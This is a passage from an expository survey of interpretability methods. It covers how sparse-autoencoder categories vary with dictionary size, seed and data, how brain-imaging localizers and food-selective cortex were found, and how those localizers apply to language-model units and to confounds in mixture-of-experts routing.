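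Different kinds of text also use different words, so the neurons might only be responding to vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tokens that appear in every sample. Only 6 to 11 distinct tokens qualified, but they made up 9–16% of the text. In OLMoE, the overlap between different kinds of text doubled, from 24% to 48%, so shared words account for some of the shared neurons. But the overlap within a kind rose too, and in all six models it stayed 37–43 percentage points higher than the overlap across kinds. The models therefore use different neurons for the same common word in a medical exam and in a piece of code, although these texts differ in format and source as well as subject.

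## Whether categories learned from the network remove the problem

Many of the findings so far depended on a list of categories that a person wrote, such as Broden's concepts or the subsets of the Pile. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns features from the network's activations, and each feature defines a category consisting of the inputs on which it is active. Two SAEs trained on the same network can differ in more than half of their features, which weakens the case for treating either set as the network's own categories. However, recent results suggest that a core of common features recurs across SAEs.

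### How an SAE produces a category set

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of the few features that are active. Training minimizes

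‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

where S(f) grows with the amount of activity in f, and λ sets how heavily that activity counts. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

The formula contains no human labels, but the analyst still chooses the dictionary size (the number of features), the sparsity (λ or k), the text that supplies the activations, and the random seed that sets the starting weights.

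The features also come without names. Usually a language model names them from the texts that activate them, so the name can depend on the text collection, as it did for BERT's neuron 221. If a category is defined only by what activates the feature, the feature matches it perfectly, just as categories copied from the routing match the experts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) make this point about precision and recall in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, and add that a useful interpretation must also be simple. A claim about what the feature detects can be wrong only once it names the category, as in "this feature detects medical text."

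### Small dictionaries miss categories and large ones combine them

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs give a complete list of indivisible categories. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

They tested for completeness by stitching, which means copying a feature from the 1,536-feature dictionary into the 768-feature one and measuring how well the enlarged dictionary rebuilds the activations. A drop in error means the feature adds information that the small dictionary lacked, while a rise means the small dictionary already had that information and now includes it twice. Features tended to lower the error if their cosine similarity with every feature in the small dictionary was below 0.7, and 657 of the 1,536 met that condition. One of them responds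 to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the small dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3.

Adding all the features below the threshold lowered the error by almost 10%. The 1,536-feature SAE's error is 18% lower, so missing categories account for roughly half of the difference. An analyst with only the small dictionary would find no unit for "make sure" and might wrongly conclude that GPT-2 has none.

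The remaining features in the larger dictionary mostly cover the same information as the small one, sometimes by combining categories. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Suppose every input is a circle, square or triangle coloured red, green or blue. A small dictionary can have six features, three for colours and three for shapes, with two active for each input. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active for each input. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they add no information. The same network would then seem to have a unit for blue when studied with the small dictionary, but not with the larger one.

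To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the 49,152-feature dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them for each direction. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

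The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may contain information that these parts leave out. A meta-SAE of another size could also give different parts. But the ones found here closely resemble the features of a 3,072-feature SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which is good evidence that large dictionaries often combine features that smaller ones represent separately.

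### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it using a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They found that one of the SAEs Google released for its model Gemma 2 2B has separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". They consider this fairly harmless because both features are easy to find.

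Feature absorption is harder to spot. Another of the SAEs has a feature that looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on the word "short". A feature for "short" is active instead and has absorbed the general feature's role. Its direction includes a small component of "starts with S". Switching off the "short" feature affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the S component from the "short" feature.

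Absorption happens because it makes the SAE sparser. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with separate features for the word and its first letter needs both to be active. If the "short" feature includes both directions, the SAE can rebuild the activations just as well with one active feature. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE's general feature was inactive whenever the specific one was present. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested on a language model, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

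Both effects change how specialized a unit looks. Suppose mathematical text consists of equal parts algebra, geometry and statistics, and an analyst scores three possible features by F1:

| Feature | F1 for "mathematics" | F1 for "algebra" |
|---|---|---|
| Active on all mathematics | 1 | 0.5 |
| Active only on algebra, after splitting | 0.5 | 1 |
| Active on all mathematics except algebra, after absorption | 0.8 | 0 |

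With broad categories, the feature from the small dictionary looks perfectly specialized and the split feature looks mediocre, but narrow categories reverse the ranking. The absorbed feature's score of 0.8 makes it look like a good detector with a little noise, but it misses a whole branch of mathematics.

Ablation can mislead in the same way. Switching off the "starts with S" feature doesn't change the model's answer for "short", so the first letter seems to matter less than it does. Studies that use SAE features to represent micro-domains, as RouterInterp does to predict routing, also depend on how finely the dictionary divides the text.

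### Training text and random seed

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) compares SAEs trained on the activations of one small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier research had found a direction in chat models linked to refusing requests. The SAE trained on web text couldn't reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features, and its most relevant feature was coarse and less effective for steering the model. An SAE trained on chat data did better at both. An analyst who had only the first SAE might have concluded that the model has no specialized unit for refusal, but that SAE more likely did worse because web text contains few examples of an assistant refusing a request.

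Training SAEs on more relevant text doesn't solve everything, though. Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs trained on general web text with SAEs trained only on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". With the SAEs trained on these sentences, changing properties such as the names took fewer feature edits. But these SAEs tended to learn many unclear features for a simple two-way distinction, such as which name comes first. And when one of two relevant properties had slightly larger activations, they tended to learn only that one.

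SAEs trained on the same text with the same settings can learn different features if their starting weights differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed and paired up their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them, and two with 131,072 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Some of the unshared features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases. When they compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

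Leask and colleagues, by contrast, found matches for 94% of features between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Their criterion was looser, since it covered only decoder directions and let several features share a match. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier GPT-2 studies used smaller dictionaries and an older type of SAE, and they found more overlap with both in their own experiments. The analyst's settings therefore also affect how unique the categories look.

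The features that don't recur may be less important. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a close match in a newly trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. Unstable features were mostly rare and responded to the surface form of the text. They didn't recur individually, but the subspaces (ranges of directions) they lay in did. SAEs trained with different seeds can therefore find the same subspace but divide it into different features, so a claim about the subspace may hold even when a claim about one feature doesn't.

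### Features in networks with random weights

A clear description doesn't prove that a feature came from training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for the random copies were similar to those for the trained models, even when the vectors for individual tokens were random too. Scores were near chance only in a control where a token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

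One possible explanation is that a network with random weights still produces related activations each time a word appears, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and single-word features are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features in the random copies mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while activity in the trained models became more spread out in later layers.

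Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models, and the gap in scores between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models. But a high average score is weak evidence of learned specialization unless the analyst compares it with the score for a copy of the model with random weights. Patterns in BERT's neurons likewise meant little without random directions for comparison.

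### Sensitivity and attempts to reduce splitting

A good description score also doesn't guarantee that a feature is active whenever its description applies. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asked it to write 10 similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, they tested 1,347 features with very good description scores. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth. Differences between the new texts and the real examples don't seem to explain these results. Human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

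Most well-described features passed this test, since the 82 are only 6% of the total. But average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85–0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92–0.94 with 65,000. Tian and colleagues also excluded rare features and those that need a long context, which together were 79% of the features at the largest size. The result therefore provides little evidence about the narrow categories that large dictionaries add.

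Some newer training methods are designed to prevent splitting and absorption. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty based on each feature's activity across many inputs at once. Suppose a general feature has a strength of 3 in each of 25 texts, and in one of them a specific feature, perpendicular to it, has a strength of 4. With absorption, a single combined feature of strength √(3² + 4²) = 5 replaces both in that text.

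| Penalty | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all activations | 25 × 3 + 4 = 79 | 24 × 3 + 5 = 77 |
| Root of summed squares for each feature, then added | √(25 × 3²) + 4 = 19 | √(24 × 3²) + 5 = 19.7 |

The usual penalty, shown in the first row, is lower with absorption, while the new penalty is lower with separate features. Jin and colleagues also weight the new penalty by how similar the two directions are, so it has little effect on unrelated features.

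On Gemma 2 2B, their method reduced both splitting and absorption without making the rebuilt activations less accurate. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, reduced both further but lost some accuracy. Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs, too, falls as the dictionary grows.

These methods help analysts who want broad categories with few exceptions, but the preference for broad categories is built into the penalty. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress real distinctions between features with similar directions.

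### Evidence for a stable core

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that all this variation is compatible with one underlying list of features. They assume that every activation vector is a weighted sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that the features combine freely. They prove that any shorter list that describes every vector exactly must use at least 2K features for some vectors. They also show that an SAE of limited size should, if its sparsity is set correctly, recover the most common features in its training text. A larger SAE should keep these and add rarer ones.

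They tested the theory on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 features. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in every larger size. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. In three hierarchies, including geography and species, the SAEs recovered both broad and narrow categories best at one of the two largest sizes. Some broad features became harder to find at medium sizes, then returned at larger sizes.

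These results are strong evidence against the view that categories simply get narrower as dictionaries grow. However, 70% of 4,000 features is only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so the results support a stable core of common categories much more than a stable complete list. It's also unclear whether they apply to features of single tokens, for which Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries. The theory's assumption that features combine freely can fail too. In the coloured-shapes example, every input has exactly one colour and one shape in fixed proportions, so nine combined features can replace the original six.

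### Discovering categories nobody thought to test

SAEs can be useful even if their categories aren't unique. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. They describe a comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers based on SAE features did no better than classifiers based directly on the model's activations. This is unsurprising, since the SAE loses some of the information in the activations. An analyst who already knows they want to test for medical text is probably better off training a probe on the activations.

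SAEs are more useful for questions whose answer is a category, such as which concepts predict clicks on a headline. In speeches from the US Congress, an SAE found features for postal reform, for criticism of Congress's inaction and for people named Katie or Kathryn. Few analysts would have thought to look for the last of these. Once an SAE has found a category, the analyst can test it on new text with other methods, and it doesn't matter whether another SAE would have found the same one. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that best suits the task.

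Finding a feature with an SAE supports the claim that a network has some direction that responds to a particular kind of input, especially if the feature recurs across seeds and dictionary sizes and has no counterpart in a copy of the network with random weights. If the SAE finds no feature for refusal, the network may still have a unit for it, which an SAE trained on chat data might find. A count of the categories an expert handles is also unreliable, because it could change with the size of the dictionary. Before claiming that a feature is active on every refusal, an analyst has to check for refusals on which it is inactive, since a narrower feature may have absorbed them.

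## Regions picked out by task contrasts, in brains and in language models

Neuroscientists who look for specialized brain regions usually start with two categories of their own, whereas a sparse autoencoder gets its categories from the network. Their main tool is the functional localizer, which presents two sets of stimuli and picks out the places that respond more to one set than to the other. Researchers now run the same comparisons on language models, sometimes using the same kinds of stories as stimuli.

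### What a contrast can find

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels. To find a region for faces, researchers show someone pictures of faces and objects and keep the voxels that respond reliably more to faces. To find the language network, they compare responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. Both tasks involve reading strings of letters, so subtracting the second response from the first should cancel the effects of reading letters and leave those of words and grammar.

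Suppose three regions respond like this, in arbitrary units:

| Region | Faces | Objects | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Subtracting the response to objects from the response to faces gives 2 for both region A and region B, so a researcher would call both face regions, although B responds as strongly to food as to faces. Region C scores 0 and goes unnoticed. Comparing faces with food would separate A from B, but only someone who already suspected a response to food would think to make that comparison.

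The choice of comparison categories can also hide relevant regions. Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, point out that some earlier studies defined food regions as those that respond more to food than to tools, which excludes any region that responds similarly to both.

Testing more categories helps, but researchers still choose which ones to include. In *Domain specificity in visual cortex*, the broadest survey at the time, Downing, Chan and colleagues (2006) showed 12 people scenes and 19 kinds of object and found selectivity for faces, scenes and bodies. Nancy Kanwisher, who took part in that survey and had earlier discovered regions for faces, told MIT News that looking only for what one has in mind can limit what one finds.

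### A component for food

Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, searched without preset categories. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which holds the fMRI responses of eight people to thousands of photographs each, and analysed the ventral visual pathway, the part of the brain that recognizes objects. Their method, non-negative matrix factorization, approximates each voxel's response as a sum over a few components:

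response of voxel v to image s ≈ Σₖ r(s, k) × w(k, v)

Here r(s, k) is how strongly component k responds to the image, and w(k, v) is how much that component contributes to the voxel. Neither can be negative. The algorithm receives only the table of responses, without image labels or voxel positions.

Khosla and colleagues chose the number of components with a statistical criterion that penalizes extra ones, which gave about 20 per person. They then kept the components that responded similarly in different people to the images everyone had seen, with a median correlation above 0.5. Five met this threshold. Four responded to scenes, faces, text and bodies respectively, and the fifth responded to food. They developed the analysis on four of the participants, registered their hypotheses, and then confirmed them on the other four.

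The four familiar components are good evidence that these categories aren't just the ones researchers happened to test. An earlier data-driven search also recovered faces, places and bodies as the dominant patterns, though only in responses to the images it included.

Khosla and colleagues named the food component after the images it responded to most strongly, a method that went wrong for BERT's neuron 221, but they checked the name much more thoroughly. People rated how prominent food was in each shared image, and the ratings still correlated with the component at 0.58 after controlling for colour, curvature and texture. The researchers also built a model to predict the component's response to new images, and its predictions correlated with real responses at 0.83. When they ran the model on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, the 1,000 with the highest predicted responses all showed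 food.

The component might also reflect how many food pictures the dataset contains. A control analysis repeated the factorization on equal numbers of images from nine categories, including faces, food, airplanes, clocks and giraffes. Only faces and food got strongly selective components. A category evidently needs more than good representation in the images to produce a component, but it can't produce one if it is missing from them.

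Earlier studies looked for food selectivity and did not find it, probably because they analyzed individual voxels, which combine cells with different preferences. Suppose 30% of a voxel's cells respond at 4 to food and 1 to everything else, and the other 70% respond at 2 to everything. The voxel's average response is then 2.6 to food and 1.7 to everything else, so a fourfold preference shrinks to a ratio of about 1.5. In the real data, the component's correlation with food ratings was 0.53, compared with 0.41 for the 1% of voxels where the component was strongest. There was no such gap for faces.

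The search used no preset categories, but Khosla and colleagues still chose the part of the brain, the rule against negative values and the cut-off for consistency, which removed about 15 of the 20 components. The remaining five accounted for about half of the repeatable variation in the more reliable voxels, so they are far from a full inventory.

### Food, colour or something to pick up

In *Color-biased regions in the ventral visual pathway are food-selective*, Pennock, Racey and colleagues (2023) located the same tissue by correlating each voxel's response with the average colour saturation of the photographs. They found two streams, one on each side of the face region. Earlier researchers had found colour-biased areas there without showing any food, but the photographs that drew the strongest responses from these streams were full of food such as bananas, donuts and pizzas.

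Food pictures tend to be colourful, so the team compared six properties of each image: saturation, warmth of colour, brightness, variation in brightness, and the areas covered by food and by circular objects. The area covered by food was the best predictor of the response in both streams, in both hemispheres and in all eight people. It was the best predictor for 69–92% of the voxels they tested in these regions, compared with 0.6–7% for saturation. Together, the six properties explained only 11–15% of the variation in a region's average response.

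They then compared pictures with and without food whose saturation had the same distribution. Food had a large effect, and saturation had a smaller, independent one. Khosla and colleagues also found a small independent effect of colour, so the two studies mostly agree. The region's label depends on the stimuli compared, since it looks like a colour region when tested with colour patches and like a food region that also responds to colour when tested with photographs of meals.

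Both studies used the same dataset. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023) also used it in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* and identified two food-selective regions. They found similar regions in a new experiment with greyscale pictures of isolated food, which is strong evidence that colour isn't necessary for this selectivity.

Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, tested the component in six new people. It again preferred food in photographs from the original dataset, and removing the colour hardly changed this. The preference was smaller for pictures of tabletops and similar spaces within reach, and it disappeared when food and other objects were cut out and shown on a white background. They conclude that the component doesn't respond selectively to all food images and that its response may depend on the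 food's surroundings. It's not clear why Jain and colleagues found a preference for isolated food, but they measured regions, whereas Fang and colleagues estimated the response of one component.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest that these regions may respond to food because it is something to pick up and use. They showed 20 people greyscale objects without backgrounds, including foods that Americans usually eat with their hands. Comparing food with animals picked out similar areas to comparing tools with animals. On average, the area picked out by both comparisons was 43% of the area picked out by either in lateral visual cortex, 36% in ventral visual cortex and 20% in a parietal region.

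The lateral result supports a link to grasping better than the ventral one does. Compared with animals, other handheld objects produced no response in the lateral region but a strong one in the ventral region. The ventral overlap between food and tools could therefore arise simply because neither is an animal. The food component comes from the ventral pathway, so its preference for food may still have little to do with grasping.

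### Why one list of functions may not be enough

Kanwisher has described the goal of this research as a precise parts list for the mind. In *Understanding brain networks and brain organization*, Pessoa (2014) writes such a list as pairs of areas and functions, (A₁, F₁), (A₂, F₂) and so on, and argues that the brain doesn't fit it. One area can serve many functions. For example, part of the medial prefrontal cortex serves both cognition and emotion. Several separate areas can also serve the same function, so that function may not depend on any single area.

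Functions can also be described at different levels of detail. The primary visual cortex detects edges or, more abstractly, supports visual perception. A region of the left temporal cortex responds to written words and to the structure of animals, among other things, and some researchers give it the single label "sensori-motor integration". Any region has a single function if the label is abstract enough, but a label like "cognition" would be too vague to be useful.

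Pessoa uses Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, to show how weak the link between a region and a function can be, even in a favourable case. In a database of imaging studies, the probability that a task involved language, given activity in Broca's area, was 0.69. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on how common language tasks are. If the calculation assumed that half of all tasks involve language, the same evidence would give a probability of only about 0.20 when one task in ten involves language.

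He prefers to study networks of areas but doesn't expect them to yield a single correct list. A clustering algorithm provides one "slice" of the brain's organization, and another division can be equally informative. Work on visual cortex supports this. In *A data driven approach to understanding the organization of high-level visual cortex*, Watson, Andrews and Hartley (2017) grouped photographs by visual properties such as the orientation of their edges. The groups didn't match ordinary types of scene, but they still produced distinct patterns in the brain's place region. *Distributed representations of behavior-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* describes each region by its response to 66 object dimensions derived from behaviour, and recovers many of the familiar preferences without starting from categories.

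"Faces" can be a good description of a brain region even if the list of categories it comes from is not the only good one, so none of this makes the face region an illusion.

### Language-selective units

Localizers are easy to apply to a language model because the stimuli are often text. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, 2024) selected the units that best separate sentences from lists of non-words. Removing these units damaged the models' performance on language tasks more than removing the same number of other units did. This contrast doesn't separate grammar from word meaning or from familiarity, so "language" may cover several kinds of unit.

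The laboratory's announcement, EPFL's *New preprint* (2025), reported that 18 models contained units like those of three human brain networks. The first is the language network. The second is the theory-of-mind network, which people use to reason about others' beliefs and wishes. The third is the multiple-demand network, which becomes more active as tasks such as arithmetic get harder. The evidence for the last two was weaker than for the language network, and a follow-up from the same laboratory tested them more thoroughly.

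### False beliefs and arithmetic

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, studied 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used two contrasts from brain imaging:

- **Theory of mind:** ten stories in which someone holds a false belief, against ten in which a photograph is out of date. Both kinds require keeping track of outdated information, but only the first kind is about a mind.
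- **Multiple demand:** hard arithmetic problems against easy ones.

For each contrast, the researchers set the top 1% of units to zero and measured the change in accuracy. They did the same with the bottom 1% and with 15 random selections. The tests were six sets of multiple-choice questions, three about false beliefs and three on mathematical or visual problems.

Removing the top units did not lower scores significantly more than removing the controls on any of the six tests. On a standard set of mathematics problems, removing the *bottom* units lowered scores the most. The comparison between contrasts was even worse for the method, because removing the units from the arithmetic contrast lowered scores on all three false-belief tests more than removing those from the theory-of-mind contrast.

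One likely reason is the small number of stories. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, has 32 layers with 4,096 outputs each, or 131,072 units. Even if false beliefs and outdated photographs had the same effect on every unit, a t-test on ten stories of each kind would give about 1,300 units, or 1% of the total, a score above 2.55. A full set of convincing top units could therefore arise by chance.

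The contrast may also subtract too much. If a model uses the same units to track an outdated belief and an outdated photograph, those units cancel out. The remaining units could be ones that respond to words such as "thinks", which the model might not need to answer the questions. A contrast that uses harder arithmetic might instead pick out units that help with any difficult question.

Jamaa and colleagues suggest using larger and more varied sets of stimuli. They also question their decision to treat the outputs of whole transformer blocks as units. These outputs are the running total to which neuron 221 belonged, and there is less reason to expect single numbers in it to be meaningful. The negative result is therefore strong evidence against this localizer, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that models lack specialized units for social reasoning.

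### Larger tests of social reasoning

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, kept the same type of unit but used 1,400 stimuli that GPT-5 wrote from examples in brain-imaging studies. Besides false beliefs, the stimuli covered moral intentions, economic games and ironic or deceitful remarks. The researchers removed at most 1% of units from 20 models. As a control, they removed the same number of units that showed almost no difference between the two conditions.

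Averaged over all models and contrasts, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 on the scale of the statistical model. This drop was 0.06 larger than the drop from removing control units, so the localized units matter more, but removing control units did about three quarters as much damage. The difference came mainly from three of the eight ways of choosing units, all of which used false beliefs or economic games. Removing units chosen with the contrast about irony and deceit did no more damage than removing control units.

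Removing the units also hurt pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as a sign that models use some of the same mechanisms for both abilities. An analyst who treats "theory of mind" and "pragmatics" as separate categories would call the units unselective, while one who uses a single category for social reasoning would call them specialized. Both descriptions may be too imprecise, because two of the contrasts also picked out units that models need for tracking objects, which doesn't require reasoning about minds.

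The strongest positive result comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by

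(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient is how much a small change in the neuron would shift the model's preference between the two answers. A localizer picks units that are more active in one condition, whereas this score picks neurons likely to affect the answer.

The top 0.1% of neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average within a domain and by 3.0% across domains. The researchers then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with their values on the alternative problem, and measured how much accuracy fell on every other task:

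| Domain of the neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The bottom row depends heavily on which tasks the researchers included. Formal reasoning has 20 tasks, while each other domain has eight or nine, so it supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average drop would be 19.1%. There is an effect for social reasoning, but it is much smaller than the headline result.

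A shared type of answer could also explain part of the pattern. Many formal tasks, including arithmetic, number sorting and predicting what a program prints, end in a number, so neurons that help produce numbers would affect all of them. Han and colleagues controlled for similar meanings in the prompts and found that GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks, separates only language from the rest. Neither check rules out neurons for a type of answer, because a model that can't do arithmetic would gain little from neurons that choose between 101 and 102. Arithmetic problems with yes-or-no answers would be a better test.

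Han and colleagues chose the four domains from neuroscience, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. They also had an algorithm group the tasks by shared neurons, and its groups matched the domains closely (0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). This is good evidence that the boundaries fit these 46 tasks. But all the tasks came from the four domains, so the algorithm could not have revealed a fifth, just as comparing faces with objects could not reveal a specialization for food.

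The three studies differ in almost every choice:

| | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Output of a block | Output of a block | Neuron inside a layer |
| Basis for selection | Difference in activity, 20 stories for theory of mind | Difference in activity, 1,400 stimuli | Estimated effect on the answer |
| Share removed or altered | 1% | Up to 1% | 0.1% |
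| Main comparison | Bottom and random units | Least responsive units | Tasks in other domains |
| Result for social reasoning | No more harm than controls | Slightly more harm than controls | Four times as much harm within the domain |

Adding more stimuli alone helped only a little. The clearest separation came from the study that also changed the unit and how it was selected, but no experiment has varied these choices one at a time.

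### A model with a map

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) describes Topo-Omni, a model that processes images, sound and text and whose units are laid out somewhat like the brain. The team placed the units on a flat sheet and trained the model further with a penalty that encourages neighbouring units to respond alike. The team then used localizers to find clusters on the sheet that respond selectively to faces, scenes, speech and language, among others.

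The strength of these preferences varied widely. The difference between the two average responses, divided by their spread (d′), was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for arithmetic against stories and 0.15 for theory of mind. If responses follow a bell curve, a d′ of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen false-belief question activates the units more than a randomly chosen false-photograph question only 54% of the time. This difference is highly statistically significant because it is consistent across 598 units, but it is weak evidence of a region for thinking about minds.

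The evidence is much better for faces. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the image-processing part reduced face recognition almost to zero but largely spared recognition of bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing units selective for those other categories left face recognition nearly intact. The map makes such units easier to target as a group, but may not cause their selectivity. A version trained without the spatial penalty matched the response profiles of human brain regions about as well as the version trained with it.

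AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the model to look for undescribed brain regions. They grouped segments of film by meaning and by the model's responses, then tested the resulting contrasts on fMRI data from people who had watched the same films. This recovered the known response to faces. It also suggested two new networks, one for animals and one for natural landscapes, mostly in the prefrontal cortex, though the evidence for both comes from a single dataset.

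An earlier study that compared indoor with outdoor scenes found no region that responded more strongly to outdoor scenes. The new contrast may have revealed one because it compares landscapes with things that aren't scenes. That comparison doesn't show whether the network responds to natural landscapes specifically or to scenes in general. Testing it with pictures of city streets would help distinguish the two.

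## How to test whether a finding survives other categories

Suppose an analyst finds that one expert in a language model receives 35% of medical tokens and 8.75% of all other tokens, and wants to write that "this expert prefers medical text". Several different facts about the network could produce those numbers, and telling them apart takes several tests.

### Confounds and conditional mutual information

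The expert may respond to something common in medical text, such as numbers and units of measurement. Suppose it takes 80% of the tokens that are numbers or units and 5% of all other tokens, whatever the subject. Suppose also that numbers and units make up 40% of the tokens in medical text, because clinical notes are full of doses and test results, but only 5% of the tokens in other text.

| Text | Expert's share of type A | Expert's share of type B | Expert's share of all tokens |
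|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 80% | 5% | 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 5% = 35% |
| Other | 80% | 5% | 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 5% = 8.75% |

The expert receives medical tokens at four times the rate of other tokens, but the difference disappears when we compare tokens of the same type. It would receive just as many tokens from an engineering manual that contained as many numbers.

Conditional mutual information turns this comparison into a single score. The analyst computes the mutual information between expert and category separately for each token type, then averages the results, weighting each type by how common it is:

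I(E; C | T) = Σ p(t) · Σ p(e, c | t) · log₂ [ p(e, c | t) / (p(e | t) · p(c | t)) ]

E records whether the token went to the expert, C is its category, and T is its token type. If a tenth of all tokens are medical, the ordinary mutual information in the example is 0.032 bits and the conditional mutual information is 0.

Whether T is a confound is a judgement about meaning. If type A were drug names, the arithmetic would be the same, but drug names are part of what makes a text medical. The expert would then be a narrow medical expert, and "prefers drug names" would be a better label than "medical" or "not medical".

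*A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi, 2026) applies this measure to a small English–German model with eight experts per mixture-of-experts layer. Its categories are lexical words (mostly irregular forms such as "became"), grammatical words (regular endings and agreement) and syntactic words (such as conjunctions). In one layer, the mutual information between expert and category was 0.115, and conditioning on language raised it to 0.124. Gopinath et al. take this as evidence that the categories aren't just a stand-in for language.

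The conclusion is right, but conditioning on language contributed nothing to it. The test set had 2,000 examples of each category in each language, so language couldn't predict category. When a possible confound is balanced like this, conditioning on it cannot lower the mutual information. Balancing the test set in advance is often the simpler way to deal with a confound the analyst already suspects.

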